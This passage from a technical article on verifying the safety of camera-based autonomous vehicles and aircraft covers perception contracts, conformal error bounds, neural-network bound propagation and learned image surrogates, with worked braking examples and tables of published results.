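An aircraft may meet light and dark stretches in any order, so Watson and colleagues also derived a bound that covers all orders. They look for a condition on where the aircraft may be at the start of a scenario, expressed as limits on the probabilities of its states. The condition must have two properties. From any start that meets it, every scenario on the list fails with a probability of at most ε. And if the aircraft survives a scenario, it must again meet the condition at the end. The second property allows the argument to repeat, so after k scenarios in any order the probability of failure is at most

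1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios alone, such a condition held with ε = 0.01, so the probability of failure over ten scenarios is at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε was 0.306, and the upper bound exceeds 80 per cent after five scenarios. This bound holds even for the worst order of scenarios, so the true probability may be lower.

The second case is a simulated model race car that estimates its position from lidar and drives on tracks made of straights, left turns and right turns. Its controller can complete every segment if the estimates are correct, so the failures come from perception errors. If the probability that the car starts exactly in the middle of the track and pointing straight ahead is at least 0.9, its probability of failure is at most 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. For tracks made of any number of straights and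 right turns, ε was 0.13. Including left turns raised it to 0.74, which makes the bound practically useless. A developer could allow the car only on tracks without left turns, which in effect narrows its operational design domain.

Watson and colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt", because both models are highly simplified. Comparisons between scenarios are probably more reliable, since the same simplifications affect each scenario.

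The bound covers every order of the scenarios on the list, but an expert has to write the list and collect images for each entry. The bright and dark sets include a wet taxiway that reflects the lights only if someone has photographed one. Dusk is between bright and dark, and Watson and colleagues leave such gradual changes to future work. Because each scenario lasts 20 steps, the bound also excludes a shadow that covers the aircraft for only three steps. Within the dark scenario, the chain still draws a new error at each step, so a worn centreline that misleads the network for 50 m would need its own scenario.

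## How can a bound on perception error prove the whole system safe?

The taxiing models gave every wrong estimate a probability and calculated how often the aircraft fails. Engineers can also look for a limit on estimation error that keeps the machine safe whatever the order or combination of errors within it. They then have to show that the real perception module stays within that limit.

### A proof in two halves

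This division of work is called assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that one part of a system behaves correctly if the other part meets a stated assumption. Somebody else then shows that the assumption holds.

For perception, the assumption takes the form of a perception contract, written M. For each true state x, M(x) is the set of estimates that the module may return. Miao and colleagues define a contract relative to a set R of safe states and a set of environment conditions. In the notation of the closed loop, where h is the sensor and perception module, g the controller and f the physics, the contract has to meet two conditions:

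- Conformance: for every state x in R and every condition e in the set, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

Suppose the car starts in R. By conformance, its first estimate lies in M(x), so by correctness its next state lies in R. The same argument applies to every later frame, so the car never leaves R.

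A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to meet, because more estimates are allowed, but it makes correctness harder to meet, because the controller must work for all of them.

Correctness does not involve images. Control engineers supply the safe set and the model of the physics, and software engineers have tools that can check the controller's actual code. Conformance, which does not involve physics, relies on computer vision researchers to supply images whose true states they know, machine learning researchers to fit M to the module's outputs, and testers to choose the states and conditions to sample. If a supplier retrains the network and the contract stays the same, only conformance needs checking again, while a carmaker's change to the brakes requires rechecking only correctness.

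### A contract for the braking car

Suppose the braking car's contract is that the estimate never exceeds 1.2 times the true distance. The car drives at 15 m/s, brakes when the estimate is 30 m or less, and needs 22.5 m to stop, including the 3.75 m it travels before its brakes take hold. Before the brake command, R therefore contains every distance of at least 22.5 m. After the command, the estimates don't matter, because the controller keeps braking until the car stops.

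The proof starts from any state in R in which the car is not yet braking. If the estimate is 30 m or less, the car brakes from at least 22.5 m and stops in time. If the estimate is above 30 m, the true distance must be above 30 / 1.2 = 25 m. The car then travels 0.75 m in one frame and is still more than 24.25 m away, so it remains in R.

For a general factor k, the same steps give

30/k − 0.75 ≥ 22.5

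so k can be at most 30 / 23.25, or about 1.29.

| Largest allowed factor | Braking is certain at | Latest brake command, if frames fall badly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 m | 24.25 m | Stops at least 1.75 m short |
| 1.29 | 23.26 m | 22.51 m | Stops just short |
| 1.4 | 21.43 m | 20.68 m | Can hit the obstacle at 4.7 m/s |

With a factor of 1.4, the proof fails for a car 22.6 m away. The car may receive an estimate of 31.6 m and roll on to 21.85 m, where it can no longer stop in time.

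This contract is stricter than the car needs because M(x) applies to each frame separately. A miss counts as an infinite distance, so a single miss breaks the contract, although the frame budget allows up to nine in a row. An engineer could add the number of consecutive misses to the state and allow a miss while that number is small, but the proof would then have to cover more states.

### From the safety requirement to the data

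For the braking car, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. A lane-keeping car has a position, a heading and a steering controller, and its perception errors vary from place to place. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built a contract for one in a simulator. The car used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They proceeded as follows:

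1. They considered positions up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided them into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
2. For each cell, they generated at least 300 camera images on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They ran LaneNet on the images and fitted a linear relation between the true and the reported values. This captures any steady bias, such as reporting the car too far to the left.
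3. They centred the allowed set on the fitted value. An optimisation program then found the nearest estimate that would make the car's tracking error grow in the next step, and they set the radius of the allowed set just below that distance. The tracking error combines the distance from the lane centre with the error in heading.
4. They wrote the contract into the C code of the controller and the physics model. CBMC, a program that checks C code against stated conditions, confirmed that the tracking error never grows.

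The fourth step matters because code can differ from the formulas it implements. For instance, C programs often calculate an angle with a special function that avoids dividing by zero, and a proof about the original formula may not hold for that function.

This method makes the contract correct by construction, then measures how often perception conforms to it. Hsieh and colleagues generated new images and counted how often LaneNet's output fell inside the allowed set. With the finest division into cells, the share exceeded 90 per cent in several of them. It was higher when they tested only on two-lane roads, because the outputs varied less.

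The outputs hardly ever matched the contract in a band of cells through the lane centre. A car there has almost no tracking error, so nearly any wrong estimate makes the error grow a little, and the allowed radius shrinks towards zero. The car is least at risk in these states, and the requirement that the error never grow was too strict for them, so a poor match does not show that the car is unsafe. An engineer would have to find a better requirement, such as one that lets the car drift slightly near the centre.

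### From the data to the safety requirement

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, worked in the other direction, first making a contract that most of the module's outputs satisfy and then checking whether it was correct. Their main case is a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away, at a height of 120 m. A network finds particular points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The environmental conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

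For each state, the contract is a ball of allowed estimates. Its centre is the typical estimate, found by regression. Its radius is large enough to contain a chosen share of the sampled estimates. To decide how many samples they needed, the researchers used Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a share in a sample can differ from the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true share ≥ share in the sample − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

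where n is the number of samples. They wanted a true share of at least 90 per cent, a gap of at most one percentage point and δ = 0.001. This takes about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

Next, they calculated the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft can reach from the given starting states if each estimate can be anything the contract allows. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, the contract is correct. If it lies partly outside, the program splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes the light conditions in which the estimates are least accurate, and fits a new contract. If it lies entirely outside a box at some moment, the program returns those starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

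After 12 rounds, the program had found a set of light conditions for which the contract was correct, and 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates satisfied the contract. The set has an irregular shape. Perception was mostly poor in dim light, but the sun at a certain angle compensated for the dimness. In normal ambient light, the same sun angle produced glare that hid the runway, which an engineer who specified only a minimum brightness would have missed.

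| Case | Estimates inside the contract | Safe simulations within the proven conditions | Unsafe simulations outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Drone flying through gates | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

For a second group of starting positions, the program returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it broke the requirement.

The proof requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but in the 30 landings 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates did, leaving an average of roughly 14 outside it per landing. The proof does not strictly apply to any landing that contains one of these. One of the 30 landings did leave the calculated reachable set, although it stayed inside the boxes. The others probably stayed within the set because an aircraft moves little during one bad estimate and the next good one corrects the error. This is a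 plausible reason to expect safety, but it is not part of the proof. By the calculation for accident-free miles, 30 safe landings only rule out a failure rate above roughly one in ten.

### The least that perception has to do

Engineers can also leave the perception module out of the analysis and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. This gives the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on perception that keeps the system safe. To find it, they work backwards from the unsafe states. In a given state, an estimate is unacceptable if the controller's response to it leads to an unsafe state, or to a state where every estimate is unacceptable. They repeat this check until it rules out no more estimates.

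In the braking example, a car that is not braking when it is less than 22.5 m from the obstacle is certain to hit it. In the last frame before that point, taken between 22.5 m and 23.25 m, the estimated distance therefore has to be 30 m or less. At greater distances, any estimate is acceptable, and so is a missed detection. So the weakest assumption restricts only one frame per approach, and only if the car is not already braking.

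Păsăreanu and colleagues, who built the probability tables for TaxiNet, applied this idea to the same taxiing system in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them, and pessimistically assumed that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. As with the probability tables, the size of the network doesn't affect the calculation.

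Li, Yang and colleagues note that such assumptions serve the same purpose as perception contracts but ignore the actual perception module. A weakest assumption can therefore be hard to test. In the braking example, a car that reaches 23.25 m without braking has received nine or ten bad estimates in a row. Whatever hid the obstacle in those frames probably still hides it, so the module is likely to fail in the one frame that matters. A tester would have to collect many of these rare approaches to measure how often it fails. The contract with the factor of 1.2 is stricter than the car needs, but a tester can check it on ordinary approaches.

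### Error bounds with a stated probability

A contract needs a figure for how far the module's estimates stray from the truth. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. A developer collects N errors, called the calibration data, and sorts them from smallest to largest. To bound the next error with probability at least 1 − α, the developer takes the error at position

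⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.

The formula works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. If the position in the formula is greater than N, the data cannot give a finite bound, so a finite 95 per cent bound needs at least 19 errors.

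The probability 1 − α, called the coverage, is an average over all the situations the data come from, so it may not hold in every kind of situation. If one approach in 20 takes place at dusk, a bound with 95 per cent coverage could fail in every approach at dusk.

The braking car also needs a bound that holds throughout an approach, not just in one frame. One way to get it is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For the 11 frames between 30 m and 22.5 m, the developer divides the permitted 5 per cent into 11 equal parts and calculates a separate bound for each frame. This requires

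(N + 1) × 0.05 / 11 ≥ 1

so N has to be at least 219 approaches. Even then, the bound for each frame is the largest error that occurred in that frame in any of the 219. A landing with 1,000 estimates would need 19,999 calibration landings.

It is more efficient to give each approach a single score, the worst error in any of its frames. For the braking car, this could be the largest ratio of estimated to true distance. With 219 approaches, the bound is the 209th smallest score, so the ten worst approaches do not affect it. If this bound is 1.2, at least 95 per cent of new approaches satisfy the contract, and by the correctness proof the car stops in all of those. But a single miss makes an approach's score infinite, so there is no finite bound if more than ten of the 219 approaches contain a miss.

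### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for the car's whole approach to an obstacle is often looser than necessary, because errors are larger in some places than in others. Suppose a module overestimates the distance by a factor of up to 1.4 when the obstacle is more than 26 m away, but by at most 1.1 when it is closer. The correctness proof fails if the 1.4 bound is used throughout. With separate bounds, the first frame within 26 m gives an estimate of at most 28.6 m, and the car brakes while it is still more than 25.25 m away.

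Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, turned this into a general method. They divide the possible states into regions and calculate a conformal bound for each region from the largest error that each calibration run produced there. A union bound combines the regions. The number of calibration runs needed depends on the number of regions and not on the number of frames, so a 95 per cent guarantee over two regions needs only 39 runs. A reachability program then calculates the reachable sets, which contain every state the machine can reach if the error never exceeds the bound for its current region. At least 95 per cent of runs stay inside these sets.

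The method was tested on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gain momentum on the opposite slope. A network estimated the car's position from images, while the controller received the true speed. The training images varied in contrast, but the calibration and test images were blurred. The error bound can therefore be valid even when the network performs worse than in training, if the calibration images resemble those in use.

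| Kind of bound | Largest width of the reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Separate bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions chosen by an optimisation program | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The optimisation program favours tight bounds in regions that the car visits often or early, because errors at the start of a run accumulate. The team used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to calculate the bounds. Using the same runs for both could make the bounds too small, because the program would have fitted the regions to those particular errors.

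The same team later let the permitted failure probability differ between regions and added a second case, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) compared the best result of the team's method with the best result of bounds for each time step.

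| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time step |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: smallest verified distance from a wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
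| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The advantage is clear for Mountain Car but tiny for the racing car. It also depends on having enough regions: with only two, the total width for Mountain Car was above 9, wider than with any of the bounds by time step. The shares slightly below 95 per cent are consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over possible sets of calibration data.

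Regions slow the calculation because a reachable set that crosses the border between two of them has errors of two different sizes, and the program has to follow each case separately. The racing car's controller multiplies the cases further because it always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues limit the number of cases by merging similar ones, which enlarges the reachable sets. With at most 25 cases per step, the calculation took 49 hours and verified a distance of 9 cm from the wall. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and verified 21 cm, and allowing more cases did not increase the distance.

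### Proved correctness, sampled conformance

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove correctness for every state and every allowed estimate, but rely on a finite set of images as evidence of conformance, meaning that perception produces only allowed estimates. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their shares as a probability that the car is safe, because they sampled states and conditions uniformly, and real cars do not encounter them that way. Miao and colleagues, who use inverted contracts to correct estimates while the car is driving, suggest that 12 of 45 unsafe simulated scenarios remained unsafe because conformance was imperfect.

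Defenders can reply that the correctness proof is still useful. A tester who finds a 5 m error at a distance of 40 m needs a contract to know whether it matters. The tester can also use the contract to see which errors matter in which states and where to collect more images. A failed conformance test also identifies perception as the part to improve, which a crash in a simulator does not. Zheng and colleagues similarly regard such specifications as records of what a learned component assumes and should deliver, not as guarantees in themselves. They cite the state-dependent bounds as a way to include measured uncertainty in the specifications.

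Another objection is that errors in successive frames are not exchangeable, because in a closed loop each estimate affects the next image. A developer who pools all frames can greatly overestimate how much evidence they have. Twenty approaches with 11 frames each give 220 frames, but if the obstacle is hard to see in one approach, most of the 11 errors in that approach will be large.

Using a single score per run answers this objection, because the errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Runs are exchangeable if each starts from a state drawn independently from the same distribution and uses the same controller. The union bound over frames is also valid, because it compares each frame of a run with the frames at the same position in other runs.

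However, this makes the bound depend on the controller. If the carmaker moves the braking threshold from 30 m to 35 m, the car slows down earlier and its camera records different images, so the old runs no longer represent the new ones. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with data from a different controller to future work, along with the transfer from simulation to the real machine.

Contracts built from images sampled state by state, as in the lane-keeping study, do not depend on the controller in this way, but the shares they yield are not probabilities per run. A developer therefore has to choose between evidence that remains valid when the controller changes and evidence that gives a probability for the whole run. Sampling by state also assumes that the estimate depends only on the current state and conditions. If the module has memory, as a tracker does, its estimate also depends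 on earlier frames. Li, Yang and colleagues' drone estimated its position partly from past images, so they sampled along its planned path to get realistic histories.

Finally, 95 per cent is a low level of assurance for a car. Up to one approach in 20 may break the bound. Most of these would probably not end in a collision, because the car can tolerate several bad frames, but the guarantee does not cover them. To lower the limit from one in 20 to one in a million with a single score per run, the developer would need at least 999,999 calibration approaches, each with known true distances.

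## Can the camera be included in the proof?

Engineers can test the conformance half of a perception contract only on a sample of images, because no finite set covers everything a camera can produce. To prove it, they would need to bound the network's output over infinitely many images at once, and they would need a mathematical description of the images the camera can produce in a given state. Machine learning researchers have built tools for computing the bounds. The description is harder to get right, and it depends on image formation, which computer vision researchers study.

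### Bounding a network over a set of inputs

Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the obstacle is 28 m from the braking car, so the car brakes as long as the estimate is at most 30 m. Let t stand for the light, from −1 (the darkest allowed) to 1 (the brightest), and suppose the perception module has only two neurons, a and b:

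a = max(0, t)

b = max(0, t − 0.5)

estimate = 28 + 4a − 4b

In dim light the estimate is 28 m. It starts to rise at t = 0, reaches 30 m at t = 0.5 and stays there, so the car brakes in any allowed light. Anyone can see this from the formula, but for a network with a million neurons a program has to calculate a bound on the estimate. There are three ways to do it, each more precise than the last:

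- Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. Here a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.5, so the estimate is at most 28 + 4 × 1 − 4 × 0 = 32 m. This is too high, because a is 1 only at t = 1, where b is 0.5.
- Linear relaxation replaces each bent function with straight lines above and below it. Between −1 and 1, a is at most (t + 1)/2, and b is at least (t − 0.5)/2. Substituting both gives 28 + 2(t + 1) − 2(t − 0.5) = 31 m. The t cancels out because the lines keep track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same light.
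- Splitting into cases removes the remaining error. If t is at most 0, both neurons return 0 and the estimate is 28 m. If t is between 0 and 1, a equals t exactly, and b is at least t − 0.5. The estimate is therefore at most 28 + 4t − 4(t − 0.5) = 30 m, which completes the proof.

Verification tools carry such lines through every layer of a network, which is called bound propagation. Branch and bound starts by bounding the whole set of inputs, splits it only where the bound is too loose, and drops each case as soon as it is settled. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce over a million. Tools therefore adjust the slopes of the lines before they split. If the lower line for b were flat, the relaxation above would give 32 m instead of 31 m. A bound that is too high doesn't show that the network is wrong. In the example, the linear relaxation alone would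 have left the verifier without an answer, although the car was safe.

The example was easy because a single number described each image. The usual set of inputs in verification lets each pixel vary a little, independently of the others. That set includes speckled images that no camera would take, and it leaves out the same scene from 0.75 m closer, which is the next image the car receives. A closed-loop proof needs the set of all images that the camera could take within a range of distances from the obstacle, for example 27.25 m to 28 m, in any allowed light.

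### Mixtures of photographs

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a somewhat more realistic set of inputs. Its network finds 23 keypoints, such as particular points on the wings, in photographs of a parked aircraft. A geometric calculation uses these keypoints to determine the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. Luo and Liu pasted people or vehicles into copies of a photograph. Their set of inputs contains every weighted mixture of the original and one to four of these copies.

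Luo and Liu also used geometry to state the requirement. From a tolerance for the aircraft's position and orientation, they worked out which combinations of keypoint errors are acceptable. An earlier method gave each keypoint its own tolerance, which has to be small enough for the worst combination. Luo and Liu instead used a solver to search for any output within the network's calculated bounds that breaks the joint requirement. If none exists, the network is certified for that set of images.

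| Pasted objects | Tolerance | Certified, joint requirement | Certified, separate tolerances | No violation in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, beside the aircraft | Full (10 degrees) | 199 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| One, beside the aircraft | Half | 196 of 198 | 0 of 198 | 198 of 198 |
| One, beside the aircraft | One tenth | 10 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 86 of 97 |
| Four, overlapping the aircraft | Full (10 degrees) | 65 of 126 | 39 of 126 | 126 of 126 |

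The large gap between certificates and tests in the last two rows probably comes mostly from loose bounds. But the random tests used only 100 images per set, so they may have missed some real failures.

The input sets remain far from what a camera sees. An image halfway between the original and a copy with a person pasted in shows a half-transparent person. The brightness tests covered changes of at most 2 out of 255 levels, which hardly anybody would notice. No mixture of these photographs shows the aircraft from the position the camera reaches a moment later.

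### The camera as geometry

Engineers can calculate the image of a simple object. In the pinhole model, all light enters the camera through a single point, and an object of width w at distance d appears f × w/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide appears 60 pixels wide at 30 m and 80 pixels wide at 22.5 m.

A ReLU network can't represent the division by d exactly, because it can only represent functions made of straight pieces. *NNLander-VeriF* avoids this problem by describing the aircraft's state with the points in the image where the ends of the runway's edges appear, instead of its position in metres. For the braking car, the equivalent would be to replace the distance with the obstacle's width in pixels, p = 1,800/d. The division then moves from the camera model to the equations of motion, where driving 0.75 m closer changes p from 60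 to about 61.5. Control engineers' tools can handle equations of that kind.

What remains of the camera is a rule for which pixels the runway's edges cross. The framework expresses this rule as a ReLU network whose weights its designers set by hand, and connects it to the network that controls the landing. The result is one network that goes from the aircraft's state to a command. The verification then has three steps:

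1. Divide the possible states into small regions.
2. Use the physics of the aircraft to calculate which commands are safe in each region.
3. Let a standard network verifier check that the combined network returns only safe commands in each region.

This proof covers every image the model can produce, but those images are black and white and contain only the two edges of a runway, without haze, shadows or tyre marks. On a real aircraft, such a controller would need other software to reduce the camera's photograph to two clean lines, and the proof does not cover that software.

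#### Certified position estimates

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach to any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign. Its camera model projects the object's corners into the image and then tests whether each pixel lies inside the outline. The model requires no training because its parameters follow from the lens and the object's dimensions.

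They used the model to generate images and trained an ordinary network to estimate the camera's pose (its position and orientation relative to the sign). They then tested this network on a regular grid of poses and derived a bound for all poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

- ε is the largest error at any pose on the grid.
- η is the spacing of the grid.
- δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. If the obstacle's width is rounded down to whole pixels, the braking car's camera sees the same 60 pixels at 30 m and at 29.6 m, and no network could tell these distances apart.
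- L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate can change with the image.

Every pose is close to a pose on the grid. If the image can change only a little between the two, and a small change in the image can change the estimate only a little, then the error cannot be much larger than at the grid pose.

For a warning sign about 36 cm wide, seen from 0.35 to 1.5 m away, the trained network's largest error over 1.58 million grid poses was 375 mm, and the certified bound was 434 mm. For a scaled-down set of runway markings seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, the bound was 2,033 mm. These bounds are very large for such short distances, although the network's median error for the sign was only 57 mm. A classical geometric method had a median error of 3.7 mm on the sign, but it gave no usable answer for 16 per cent of the poses, and its orientation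 was wrong by up to 66 degrees on others. The network gave a usable answer for every pose.

The step from the grid to the poses in between is the weakest part of the argument. A tiny movement can flip a whole pixel in a black-and-white image, so strictly speaking no finite L₁ exists, but the calculations use L₁ = 1. They also use δ = 0 because no two poses on the grid produced the same image, although Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that poses less than a pixel apart must produce the same image. The 500,000 test poses that stayed within the bound came from the same grid, so they don't test it between grid points. A trial with a real camera covered other poses, but only within a region about 20 cm across.

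### Rendering a whole range of views at once

Streets contain more than flat signs, and Gaussian splatting is a newer way to represent such scenes. A program fits hundreds of thousands of soft, partly transparent blobs of colour to photographs of a place. To draw the scene from a new position, it projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours from front to back at each pixel. Because the scene comes from photographs, it can look like a real place.

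*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single camera position with a range of positions. It carries linear bounds through every rendering step, as a verifier does through the layers of a neural network. This produces two images that give lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colours over the whole range.

Sorting the blobs from front to back is a problem when the camera's position is uncertain, because their order is then uncertain too. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, a simple bound allows for all three at full strength, and the pixel may come out white. Li, Ji and colleagues therefore replaced sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs, which gives the same image for a fixed camera and tighter bounds for a range of positions.

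The method handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but its bounds were wide. A gap of 1.73 between the two images at a pixel would mean the pixel could be anything from black to white. For a toy bulldozer and camera movements of up to 10 cm, the average gap was 0.85, compared with 0.31 among randomly sampled views. The calculation took 45 minutes for an 80 by 80 pixel image. For an airport scene at 160 by 160 pixels, the gap was 0.64, compared with 0.07 among sampled views. Dividing the range of positions into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

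A network verifier given only the darkest and brightest images of the airport would also have to consider many images that no camera position produces, and some of these might hide an obstacle completely. The linear bounds keep more information because they relate each pixel to the camera's position, so a verifier that used them directly could probably do better.

### Learned surrogates for the camera

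A perception surrogate is a network trained to generate the image the camera would see in a given state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) traces the approach to 2022 work by Sydney Katz and colleagues on Boeing's taxiing task. Katz's team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on flight simulator images. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second tries to tell them from the originals, and the first improves until the second can no longer do so reliably.

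Their GAN takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. They trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN, connected it to the perception network, and verified the combined network for each cell in a 128 by 128 grid of starting states. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels.

Feiyang Cai and colleagues verified the taxiing task again in 2025 and added a harder one, in which a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. They used a GAN with four latent variables to generate images of the road. Their verifier was inconclusive for 38 per cent of the starting states.

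#### Whether a surrogate should include variation

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute such results to the latents. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values corresponds to real conditions. Engineers choose a wide range to be safe, and the verifier then has to consider many images that the camera would never produce.

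They therefore trained a surrogate without latents, which generates exactly one image for each state. Training covers small patches of each real image in turn, measures how much the controller's command changes, and gives more weight to patches with a larger effect. A second loss term penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the generated image and for the real one. In a simulated braking task and three standard control tasks, the bounds on how far the system stays from violating its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

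Akinwande and colleagues object that such a surrogate leaves out the variation that makes verification hard. If it generates one image for an obstacle at 25 m, the proof covers only one lighting condition and omits others, such as glare or dusk. Training the surrogate on the controller's responses also ties it to that controller, so a developer who retrains the controller may have to retrain the surrogate.

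### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but make each one a physical quantity. In their colour version of the braking task, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The surrogate, which they call a world model, first turns the state into an image through a stack of layers. The latent then scales each colour channel and makes it brighter or darker. This helps to keep the scene's geometry dependent on the state and its lighting dependent on the sun. Standard verifiers can handle every operation in the model except the multiplication of the image by the latent, and products have a known relaxation.

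The training images came from 240 runs in the CARLA simulator. In each run, a car drove towards the obstacle while the sun stayed fixed. The runs produced 13,056 frames, each reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Training took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

They compared images generated by each surrogate with frames left out of the world model's training data. The average pixel error runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the difference between black and white. Structural similarity measures how closely local patterns match, and equals 1 for identical images.

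| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | Average pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN from 2022, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Smaller imitation of it | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey images | GAN from 2025 | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey images | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
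| Braking, colour images | GAN from 2025 | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour images | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison somewhat favours the world models on the braking task. They learned from the same set of simulated drives that supplied the test frames, whereas only Cai's team knows which images the GANs learned from. The colour model also received the true sun altitude for each frame, while the GANs' latents were set to the middle of the range.

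### Five analyses of 10,000 cells

In the braking task, the car starts up to 60 m from the obstacle at up to 30 m/s and must stop before reaching it. The starting states are divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The perception network estimates the distance 20 times per second, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a brake command. Akinwande and colleagues apply up to five analyses to each cell, starting with the one that needs the least computation and stopping once the cell is decided.

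1. Falsification simulates 5,000 randomly chosen starting states and latents from the cell. If any run ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as falsified.
2. Forward analysis bounds the images, then the distance estimates, the brake commands and the next states, and repeats this frame by frame. It verifies the cell if the car has certainly stopped before it could have reached the obstacle.
3. Adaptive refinement splits the cell into smaller ones and repeats the forward analysis with tighter bounds. At this stage the program also adjusts the slopes of the linear relaxations.
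4. Symbolic analysis bounds several frames in one calculation. Frame-by-frame bounds lose the connection between one state and the next, much as interval arithmetic lost the connection between the two neurons.
5. Backward analysis starts from the collision and calculates which earlier states could lead to it. If the states reached by the forward analysis at some point contain none of these, the cell is safe.

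The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics processor.

| | Cai and colleagues, grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues, same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues, colour world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| of these, by forward analysis | | 2,208 | 305 |
| by refinement | | 551 | 156 |
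| by symbolic analysis | | 3 | 0 |
| by backward analysis | | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Still open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

Backward analysis verified most of the cells, including every cell that Cai and colleagues had verified. Symbolic analysis settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues don't know why it helped so little.

Most of the computing time went to the difficult cells. On the grey images, the first 80 per cent of cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20 per cent took 880. Of the 1,825 open cells in the colour version, the program had not yet analysed 1,822. If computing time follows the same pattern, finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

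The complete result applies to the 2025 GAN, whose structural similarity was only 0.449. The proof for the far more faithful colour world model is unfinished. Akinwande and colleagues also do not guarantee that their results hold despite rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

#### How much of the result depends on perception

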